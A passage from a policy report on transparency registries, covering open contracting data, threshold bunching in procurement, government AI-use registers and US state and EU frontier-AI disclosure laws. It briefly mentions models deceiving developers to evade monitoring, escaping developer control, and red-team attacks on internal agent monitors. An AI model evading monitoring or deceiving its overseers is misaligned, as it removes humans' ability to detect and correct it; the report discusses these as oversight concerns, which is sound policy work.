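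Pelican checks much more than a validator does, but it tests only whether data is plausible. Its checks over time would detect that a government had deleted a contract, but probably not that it had changed a price in an old release. Many contracts priced just below a legal threshold could also pass every check on single contracts, because each value is plausible on its own.

Canada's federal purchasing department, PSPC, converted 250 contracts to the standard as a pilot and published what it learned, including several sources of bad data. Some contracts in its system had amendments but no original. PSPC left these out of the sample, so the published records look cleaner than the system they came from. Buyers had entered some start and end dates wrongly, and they typed the reasons for their decisions and the project milestones into optional free-text boxes with no common template. Many planning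 documents existed only on paper or as email attachments, so PSPC omitted the planning part of the standard.

The contracting system also had no standard link to the finance system, so staff had to match purchase orders to contracts one at a time, which is feasible for 250 contracts but impractical for a whole government. For privacy and security reasons, PSPC replaced suppliers' business numbers with random four-digit codes, so nobody can use the codes to find the same company in another dataset. An AI registry that replaced data-centre operators' names with random codes would lose traceability in the same way.

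Most of these faults began years before anyone thought of publishing the data. PSPC's remedy was a new purchasing system that would capture structured data as buyers worked. AI companies may be better placed, since they presumably have good internal logs of their training runs. But their reasons for releasing a model could easily be as poorly recorded as the reasons for a Canadian contract.

### Fifty-two publishers after a decade

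According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *$17 Billion better spent, 19 million people served* (2026), 52 publishers met the minimum standard in 2025, up from 48 in 2024. The *OCP Annual report 2026* (2026) gives the number as 51. The new publishers include the national governments of Brazil and Tanzania. Portland, Oregon, became the first government of any kind in the United States to publish in the format, and Bangkok the first in Southeast Asia. In February 2025 the United Kingdom became the first G7 country to introduce a new purchasing regime based on the standard.

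OCDS has far fewer publishers than IATI (52 against 1,754), but one OCDS publisher can be a national government with thousands of buyers. When OCP introduced Pelican, OCDS publishers had already filed tens of millions of contracting processes, compared with about a million activities in IATI. Coverage was still low. *State of the Evidence* (McDevitt, 2022) cites an estimate that governments openly publish information on less than 3% of the $13 trillion they spend on contracts each year.

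OCP attributes most gaps to the lack of a law requiring publication and the difficulty of collecting the data. Money can help with both. In Tanzania, the World Bank tied loan payments to progress on electronic purchasing and open contracting data. But depending on donors is risky. OCP hoped that 16 projects and organisations would find outside funding in 2025, but only 8 did. That year, the United States cut the USAID grants that many of OCP's partners relied on.

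### What happened to contracts after the data came out

*The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) may be the most relevant study for an AI registry. The EU had published notices about public contracts for years. In July 2015 (the date given in Sanchez-Graells, *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*), it made them available for bulk download in one consistent database. The study therefore comes close to separating the effect of making data usable from the effect of disclosing it.

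EU rules on publishing notices apply only above certain contract values. Duguay and colleagues compared changes in contracts above and below those thresholds, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, should cancel out. After the data was released, officials became more likely to award contracts above the thresholds through open bidding. Closer scrutiny by journalists and campaign groups could explain this, as could national regulators learning from the data.

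The same contracts also became more likely to need costly modifications after they were awarded. An official who knows from experience that a supplier is unreliable can quietly avoid it when choosing whom to invite, but not in an open competition. Scrutiny had pushed officials towards open competition, which looked best in the data. An AI company under similar scrutiny might favour safety tests that are easy to report over more useful ones that are harder to explain.

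The evidence for lower prices is weaker. Acquisition Talk's *Can open data improve procurement outcomes?* (2020) quotes the abstract of a 2019 draft, which reported that prices fell. The Open Contracting Partnership has put the fall at about 8%, apparently based on that draft. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention lower prices, so the 8% figure shouldn't be used to argue for open data.

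Results from individual countries are weaker still. In *Measuring the benefits of open contracting*, Adam, Fazekas and Tóth (2020) matched similar contracts from before and after reforms in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia. They found no consistent short-term effect large enough to matter for policy. OCP helped pay for the study, which makes the finding more credible because a funder would have hoped for a different result.

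After Mexico moved to the OCDS format in November 2017, the average number of bids per contract rose, but the share of contracts with only one bidder also rose, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Adam and colleagues could compare only three months before the change with three months after it, federal elections took place around the same time, and about a fifth of contracts had no bid count. In Paraguay, the share of contracts won by repeat winners increased by 5% in the year after a new portal opened. Buyers gave companies eight more days to bid, perhaps because of a new electronic system for complaints.

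Slovakia had the most encouraging results, although its reform, a 2011 law requiring buyers to publish their contracts online, was unrelated to OCDS. In the more consistent of two samples, the share of contracts with a single bidder fell by 19 percentage points. But the government also changed, and other purchasing rules changed soon after the law came in.

One year may be too short, because journalists and companies need time to start using the data. Adam and colleagues also chose countries that already published a lot, which left less room for improvement. McDevitt reviewed more than 60 studies of open contracting in a broad sense and judged about two-thirds largely positive, especially on cost and competition. Most of those studies credit electronic purchasing systems or transparency platforms in general, which change how governments buy as well as what they publish. There is little evidence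 that the data format alone improves anything. It does reliably provide material for analysis, including analysis of how officials avoid the rules.

### Counting the contracts that moved

Suppose a law requires open bidding for contracts worth €100,000 or more. To avoid this, some officials will estimate a €105,000 contract at €98,000. Nobody can detect this from one contract, but many such contracts will create a pile-up below the threshold, called bunching, and usually a gap above it.

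To measure the pile-up, an analyst groups contracts by estimated value and counts them. The next step is to fit a line or curve to the counts while leaving out a window around the threshold, because the pile-up would otherwise pull the curve upwards and hide part of itself. The curve then gives the number of contracts to expect inside the window if the rule didn't exist. In this invented example, the counts outside the window fall by five from each group to the next, so a straight line is enough:

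| Estimated value | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €70,000–80,000 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| €80,000–90,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| €90,000–100,000 | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| €100,000–110,000 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| €110,000–120,000 | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| €120,000–130,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| €130,000–140,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The number of extra contracts is

B = observed − expected = 80 − 45 = 35

Economists often divide this by the average expected count per group in the window below the threshold, so that they can compare thresholds of different sizes:

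b = B ÷ expected = 35 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.78

There are 78% more contracts just below the €100,000 threshold than the line predicts. The 35 extra contracts match the 35 missing between €100,000 and €120,000, as should happen if officials lowered the estimates of contracts in that range to just under the threshold. If they had split large contracts instead, the total number would have gone up.

Because real data is messier, researchers usually fit a polynomial, a curve that can bend several times, and choose how flexible to make it and how much data to leave out. To find the margin of error, they reshuffle the differences between the curve and the data, refit the curve many times and see how much B varies. Round numbers also cause problems, because people tend to estimate values such as €100,000 or €95,000 whether or not these are legal thresholds. *Recurrent losers* (2026), a study of public contracts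 in the Philippines, found that budgets clustered at some values that matched no approval limit.

### Czech contracts before and after a new threshold

When a law changes a threshold, researchers can distinguish manipulation from the ordinary clustering of contract values at round numbers. In July 2006, the Czech Republic introduced new thresholds below which officials could choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least five. *Manipulation of procurement contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) compared contract values before and after the change and found bunching below the new thresholds in construction and services, and less of it in goods.

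*Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), an earlier draft of the published article, sets out the calculation in detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Fitting a curve gave 581 extra contracts for construction, 282 for goods and 501 for services, together about 11% of all contracts officials awarded under the new procedure. For construction, b was 9.35, compared with 0.78 in the invented example.

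The comparison with earlier years gave smaller but still large effects. After the reform, the number of construction contracts in the group just below the threshold rose by 156%, allowing for general year-to-year changes. This method assumes only that the pattern of contract values would otherwise have stayed the same, not that it would have followed a smooth curve.

Palguta and Pertold also considered whether the pile-up arose because the government had begun to need more projects of that size. If so, it should have moved upwards as construction prices rose, but it stayed at the legal limit through 2010. The rule itself is therefore by far the most likely cause.

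They then looked at who won. Czech law at the time allowed companies to issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so nobody could trace the owners. These anonymous companies were three times as likely to win manipulated contracts as other contracts. An official who only wanted to save time would have no reason to prefer them, so this is good evidence that some officials were hiding favouritism. It doesn't show that most were, because anonymous companies won only about 2.6% of all contracts in the draft, and even a threefold increase probably left most of the manipulated ones with companies whose owners were known.

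### Officials with better reasons

Italian officials seem to have bunched contracts below thresholds for different reasons. In *Procurement with Manipulation* (2022), Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues studied public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials had more freedom to choose bidders for contracts below €200,000 and €300,000. They estimated about 400 extra contracts below the first threshold and 253 below the second. Agencies with appointed heads, such as ministries and the national road authority, ran only about a sixth of the projects but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the extra contracts. Cities and provinces, whose leaders were elected, showed no clear bunching.

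The manipulated projects finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. Officials gave more repeat business to companies, which were also less likely to go bankrupt. When a 2006 reform moved the threshold, manipulation decreased and results got worse, particularly at the agencies with appointed heads. Adjusting the values was illegal, but on average it seems to have led to better roads and buildings, perhaps at higher prices. In a summary for VoxEU, the same economists explain that their results are consistent with officials taking no bribes, but also with officials taking bribes and still choosing good builders.

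Coviello and colleagues suggest that the quality of a country's institutions explains why results differ between studies. Research on Hungary found higher prices and politically connected winners, much as in the Czech case, while research on US federal purchases found that manipulated contracts performed better.

Colombia is a useful test because its officials must hold some kind of auction on both sides of each threshold and can't hand-pick the winner on either. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) finds that contracts still bunch below the thresholds. Larger purchases require a more complicated auction, so many officials are probably just avoiding work. The thresholds also depend on an agency's annual budget, and two agencies of almost the same size can face different limits. In 2019 the lower threshold was about $7,100 for one group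 of agencies and $11,000 for the next. Because each group's contracts bunched below its own limit, a general preference for certain prices can't explain the pattern.

Ivars and Olave Cruz distinguish between shifting, where an official lowers the value of one contract, and splitting, where an official divides it into several. Shifting was the main method at the lower threshold, where it reduced the final price and left the number of bidders unchanged. Splitting seems to have been more common at the higher threshold. Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for split contracts by searching for groups of contracts from the same agency with similar types, dates, values and durations. A registry needs all of those fields for anyone to repeat the search.

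### From a pile-up to a suspect

All of these studies measure what a large group of officials did. In the invented example, 80 contracts fall just below the threshold and 35 of them shouldn't be there, but the table doesn't show which 35. An investigator who accused all 80 buyers would be wrong about 45 of them.

Testing each agency separately can help identify which ones may be keeping contracts below a threshold. Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, used EU data on more than two million contracts to test whether the number of contracts dropped suddenly at the EU threshold for each agency with enough contracts. Between 10% and 13% of agencies had a high probability of bunching, and those agencies were less likely to use competitive procedures. Their contracts below the threshold cost 18–28% more on average, although agencies that bunch may differ from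 others in ways that also affect prices.

Testing thousands of agencies produces false alarms. At the conventional 5% significance level, a test will flag about one honest agency in twenty by chance, so some of the 10–13% may have done nothing unusual. The method works better for choosing whom to audit than for deciding who is guilty. It cannot test small agencies because they sign too few contracts.

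Another way is to combine bunching with a separate warning sign. In the Philippines, *Recurrent losers* looked for pairs of companies in which one kept winning and the other kept losing to it, a possible sign that the loser's bids were fake. In the latest of the study's three congressional terms, 22% of contracts with such a pair had a budget within 5% below an approval limit, compared with 10% in markets with no sign of fake bidding. Neither sign proves collusion, but contracts with both are a good place for an auditor with limited time to start.

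The absence of a pile-up doesn't prove honesty either. An official who splits a €150,000 contract into three contracts of €50,000 leaves none near a €100,000 threshold. Another might file a truthful estimate just below the limit and then add work after signing. An analyst can catch the added work if the publisher keeps the first estimate and the final cost under the same code, as OCDS allows.

Legal thresholds for training computation give AI developers a similar incentive, though there are far fewer large training runs than public contracts. The Czech study was possible only because the government collected data on contracts both above and far below the new limits. An AI registry would likewise need records of training runs below the threshold.

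## Registers of deployed AI systems

The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United States publish registers of the algorithms and AI systems their public bodies use. The European Union has passed a law to create a database of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Governments designed these registers for public services and other sensitive settings, not for frontier model releases, but they are the closest existing trials of a deployment record.

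### Optional and compulsory filing

In November 2021, the British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing an algorithmic tool and its effect on decisions. Filing was optional until 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the public repository had 59 records by May 2025, and public bodies had added 53 of them in the previous twelve months. About six records therefore came from more than two years of voluntary filing.

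The total reached 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 from 73 public bodies. The duty now also extends to arm's-length bodies, which run public services at some distance from ministers. The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

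The government also met its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. But departments drew up the list themselves, so a tool they overlooked wouldn't count as missing.

The Dutch register contained about 160 algorithms when Janssen (2023) studied it in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, and no law required anyone to file. According to a Dutch government letter, members of parliament introduced several motions about the slow progress, and ministries responded by promising a deadline for their high-risk AI systems. By 5 June 2026 the register had 1,450 descriptions, up 40% in eleven months (monthly totals are in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026)). The dashboard also shows 513 "affiliated" organisations, but many of them have published nothing. Amsterdam had published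 69 descriptions, Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

In the United States, federal agencies must list their AI uses every year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the rules for the latest round in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is most basic and applied research. Other agencies must list uses in development as well as those in operation, and must report a discontinued use once more before dropping it.

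The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The think tank Brookings puts the increase at 69% in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The percentages differ because they are based on different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, while PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133, which matches the lower growth rate. The larger total is probably from a later version of the same inventory. If the register had dated and kept each version, both outlets could have specified which one they used.

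Neither figure measures how fast the government adopted AI. Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer instructions about what to report, and only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

### Fields and downloads

The American inventory is the easiest to analyse. Each agency must post its public list as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. The fields include the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor and the start date. If an agency classes a deployed use as high-impact, it must also report whether it tested the system before deployment, whether anyone independent reviewed it, and whether people can appeal against its results.

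Publishing a register in several formats can cause confusion when the files have different dates. The web page for EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists the spreadsheet with a date of 4 May 2026 and the CSV with a date of 7 April. The contents may be identical, but a reader can't tell without comparing them.

OMB also allows agencies to delete use-case codes from the public file. Each use has a permanent code within the government, which an agency may never reuse. Without these codes, outside researchers often have to match records from one year to the next by name, so a renamed use looks like one that ended and another that began.

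British records are harder to combine. GOV.UK, the government's website, provides some details in machine-readable form, such as the publication date and template version. Tesseract Academy still had to collect the records and structure each one before analysing them as a set.

The Dutch Algorithm Register shows each algorithm's status and any impact assessment. If a publisher leaves the assessment blank, the register displays "Field not filled in", as in one municipal entry. This is clearer than an empty space, but readers still can't tell whether the organisation did no assessment or did one and didn't report it.

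### What auditors found in the American inventories

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies. Fifteen had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required fields, such as the stage of development, and two listed things the agencies later decided were not AI.

Some agencies didn't file at all. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, and that its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. The agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since 2021, and FedScoop reports that it had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024. Officials told GAO that they had ended, paused or never deployed all 21 by March 2025, but the rules still required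 the agency to report such uses. GAO found the gap because it could ask for the internal list, which readers of the public register could not do.

An inventory can also follow the rules and omit most of an agency's AI uses. The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active uses in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that it did not have to publish 65 of them because they were either too sensitive or exempt research. The public could therefore see at most 61, or 48%. If agencies published the number of exempt uses, without their details, readers could at least calculate that percentage.

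Brookings found that the latest inventory still lacked some of the required risk-management information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. The definition of high-impact also narrowed. In 2024 agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, but in 2025 they had to flag only AI that was "the principal basis" for them. Of the roughly 200 flagged uses that Brookings could match between the two years, agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Agencies cited the new wording in more than half of the 32 cases. The systems themselves may not have changed, so a register needs to store the definition in force alongside each answer.

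### The EU database after the Digital Omnibus

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires registration, Article 71 sets up the database, and Annex VIII lists the fields. Companies that supply AI for listed high-risk purposes, such as policing, education and managing workers, must register each system before putting it on the market. Each entry includes the system's trade name, intended purpose and current status. Most of the information will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026), and under the law it is meant to be machine-readable.

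Public authorities that plan to use such a system also register and select the supplier's entry for it, according to a passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. This links the record of a product to the record of its use, so a reader could start from a faulty product and find the authorities that rely on it.

In July 2026 a European Union law known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. Article 6(3) lets suppliers decide that a system is not high-risk, even though its purpose is on the list, if it poses no significant risk of harm. These suppliers must still register, but the Omnibus deletes the fields for a short summary of the grounds for the decision and for the countries where the system is available. The entry will still name the legal condition the supplier relies on. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but outsiders lose the explanation they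 would need to challenge an exemption.

The Omnibus leaves the deadline for registration unclear. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Section 3 lists registration among suppliers' general duties. But the article on registration, Article 49, is in Section 5, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that registration appears to have moved to the second half of 2027, but that the unchanged article could imply a deadline of 2 August 2026.

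The later date is probably the better reading, because Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk. Until it applies, a company can argue that it has nothing to register. Either way, the number of entries in the database would be a poor measure of coverage for now.

The gap in the register will last longer for older systems. The high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before the new dates only once their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a system is missing from the register in 2028, its supplier may have broken the law or may have started selling it in 2027. An outsider would need the date of first sale to tell which.

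### One update and fifty records

Registers of deployed AI systems count different things. British bodies file one record for each algorithmic tool, and since 2024 the template has separated information about models and datasets more clearly (Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024). American agencies list uses of AI. In the Netherlands, each organisation describes the algorithms it uses, so a product that all 342 municipalities bought could appear 342 times. The EU will register AI systems and public authorities' use of them.

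Suppose a company replaces version 4.0 of a language model with version 4.1. The model runs in three products, and a government department uses those products for fifty purposes. The number of new records depends on the filing rule:

| Filing rule | New records | What a reader learns about the update |
|---|---|---|
| One for each model version | 1 | When version 4.1 became available |
| One for each product, refiled when its model changes | 3 | Which products run version 4.1 |
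| One for each use, refiled when its model changes | 50 | Which of the department's tasks depend on it |
| One for each use, whatever the model version | 0 | Nothing |

The American inventory is closest to the last row. It has fields for the vendor and the system, but not for the model version. An agency could test version 4.0, answer "yes" to the question about testing before deployment, and then move to version 4.1 without changing its answer.

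OMB also complicates the count by letting agencies report twenty common uses collectively, including writing first drafts and transcribing meetings. If thirty of the department's fifty uses were different offices writing first drafts, it could report them as a single entry, reducing its total from fifty to twenty-one. This saves work and probably loses little information, since high-impact uses still need their own entries. But two departments with the same software and habits could report very different totals if only one used this option.

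A registry needs separate records for versions, products and uses, linked by codes, because no single type of record can be used to answer every question. If a company moved three products with fifty uses between them to version 4.1 of its model, it would file one new version record and change the model code in the three product records. The fifty use records would not change, since each contains the code of its product. Software could then follow the codes from version 4.1 to all fifty uses and flag those last tested before the switch. The registry would still have to define what counts as a new version, because developers can retrain or adjust a model many times without changing its name, particularly one that only their own staff use.

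### Models that developers use themselves

None of the four registers would list a model that an AI company uses only for its own research. Three cover only government bodies, and the EU's list of high-risk purposes does not include AI research. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose four categories of information about these models, and they weigh the risks of each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosure |
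|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal AI computation these models receive | Competitors learn the company's strategy or accelerate their own internal research |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Competitors learn how the company works; the press and regulators take an interest |
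| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the controls |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Weak procedures damage the company's reputation, so it may avoid looking for them; rivals cite them to excuse their own |

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. A company could publish how its models are related after a short delay, and publish an index of computing use instead of the raw figures. They also distinguish methods of training a model to behave well, which companies can usually describe safely, from the specific monitors that catch violations. Reputation is harder to protect, because a confidential report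 keeps bad practice out of the newspapers but still reveals it to the regulator, as is presumably intended.

If companies won't disclose everything, the paper prioritises four items: the worrying behaviours a company monitors for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, its safety mitigations, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. Only the last includes a number. The others would mostly be free text, which is hard to compare between companies. Some of the lower-priority items would suit a registry better. For example, the paper already sorts how long a model works without direction into seconds, minutes, hours or days, which is nearly a codelist.

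Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had been running, but judged both less important than what the models do and how the company monitors them. That is reasonable for a report about risk, but it would be a serious omission in a registry, because nobody can calculate coverage without a total. The information should take little extra work to provide, since Charnock and colleagues already expect each developer to compile an inventory of its internal models.

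Charnock and colleagues would apply the 90-day limit for benchmark scores to standalone reports too, with an earlier report after any significant change in use. Reporting only when a company releases a model would miss internal work unconnected to that release. The 90-day limit matters because the earlier report depends on the company recognising and admitting a significant change.

The paper concedes that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because others can later use their published statements as evidence against them. That is too optimistic. A written record exposes a false statement only if somebody learns the truth, and the Small Business Administration's missing inventory went uncorrected for years despite a legal duty to publish it. Giving outsiders access is a better safeguard. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit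 that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A deployment record could include the date and scope of such an inspection, so that readers could distinguish what an outsider had examined from what the company had only reported.

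## Disclosure laws for frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety documents, and the European Union has rules for many of the same companies. The state laws cover the commercial models that the registers of deployed systems leave out. None of them creates a register of models, which researchers had originally proposed.

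### The register that researchers proposed

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) argued that governments should start by finding out who was training the most powerful models. It proposed that developers register any model above a threshold slightly higher than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. A company that gave a deceptive description could lose its registration.

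The proposal would also have made it illegal to use an unregistered model. A bank buying access to a model would then have had its own reason to ask for proof of registration, so the government wouldn't have had to find every unregistered model itself.

McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, turned this into a detailed design. Besides the fields described earlier, their registry would record whether a model is open-source, how it works in outline, what it is for and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers that didn't comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover. To save work, developers could group related models into families and update the entries for only the most capable ones, but a cheaper model that far more people use could then have an outdated entry.

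Both proposals would have kept most of the information confidential. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have put details of such models in a public database. They thought some commercial details deserved protection so that companies would keep innovating. Their plan would let governments share other information with the public, but it doesn't specify which. The state laws that followed make more information public but leave out most of the technical fields.

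### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of SB 53 word for word. The Illinois House passed the Senate's version of SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and the bill history on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no further amendments. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

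All three states define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, such as how they identify dangerous capabilities and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps to create certain weapons, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

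In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from August 2026 |
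| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Public | Framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | List of models with systemic risk |
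| Government only | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same, plus any unredacted audit report the state holds | Information and model access that regulators request |
| Deadlines | Report by release; changed framework in 30 days; incidents in 15 days; internal-use summaries every three months by default | Same, but incidents in 72 hours | Same as New York, plus the audit report 30 days after the developer receives it | Commission must keep its list up to date |
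| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other legal duties | Same | Same | Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information in its list |
| Maximum penalties, including for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties |
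| File format | None | None, but the state can make rules | Machine-readable for some summaries | Word form for model documentation |

In any of the three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the figure for the maximum EU fine comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

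### A compute threshold without compute figures

The states' transparency report has seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework.

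The list doesn't include training computation, chips, parameter count or training data. The laws therefore use training computation to decide who must report, but don't require anyone to report it. Example Labs, the invented company that trained a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 9.4 × 10²⁵, would probably publish nothing under these laws. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a company that was actually below the threshold. They also couldn't look for bunching around the threshold without figures from both sides of it.

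By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department can only make recommendations, but a simple one that could help with verification would be to publish the total computation for each model.

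The revenue test is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it creates another gap. A company could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and still have little revenue. It would have to publish only the seven basic items. It would also have little reason to fear a fine for leaving them out, since in all three states the civil penalties for missing documents apply only to large developers.

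The EU's list should be more informative because it names models. Article 52(6) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders can compare that list with their own estimates. Epoch AI counted twelve notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If one of the twelve were missing from the Commission's list, researchers could ask whether Epoch's estimate was wrong, the developer had failed to notify the Commission, or something else explained the omission.

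### Internal models and incidents

Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer's staff could therefore use a new model for six months without the developer having to publish a transparency report on it, even if the model was writing much of the company's training code.

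Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, every three months by default. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the responsible office to agree to the change. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. The public can read how a company plans to manage these risks, since that is one of the framework's ten topics, but not the results of its assessments.

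Incident reports are confidential too. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If California reports four incidents, readers won't know whether four companies had one each or one company had them all. The laws cover so few companies that any more detail could identify them.

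Some of this secrecy is justified, because a description of how a model evaded monitoring could help someone else do it. But the states could safely publish the date each internal-use summary arrived, so that outsiders could tell whether a company was filing on schedule without seeing the contents. None of the three laws requires this.

The rules on redaction are better designed. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. The required description is the marker for withheld values that the aid standard lacks, and the permitted grounds for redaction could become a codelist with few changes.

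### Public documents that software can't compare

SB 53 does little to standardise developers' reports, although one of its opening findings is that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". Each developer posts its documents on its own website in whatever format it likes, and can include the required information in a longer system card. California doesn't publish a list of the developers covered, so a researcher who wants every transparency report has to work out which websites to search.

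Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The requirement seems to apply from January 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework the summaries depend on. During that year, developers will presumably summarise the assessments they already carry out under California's law.

The Illinois machine-readability requirement doesn't cover the seven basic items, which are the easiest to put in a table. A release date or a list of languages can stay in a PDF, while several paragraphs about biological weapons must be machine-readable. The law also doesn't define "machine-readable" or list the fields a file should contain. One company might publish a table with a row for each test, and another a file with a single field containing three pages of prose. A program could open both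 files, but only the first would help anyone compare results. Some lawyers may argue that a searchable PDF is enough.

New York could require machine-readable disclosures without a new law. The office that administers the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it and can consider further publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore specify fields, codes and a file format. The European Commission provides a Model Documentation Form, which gives companies a common template. But the form is a Word document, so someone has to extract the answers before software can compare them reliably.

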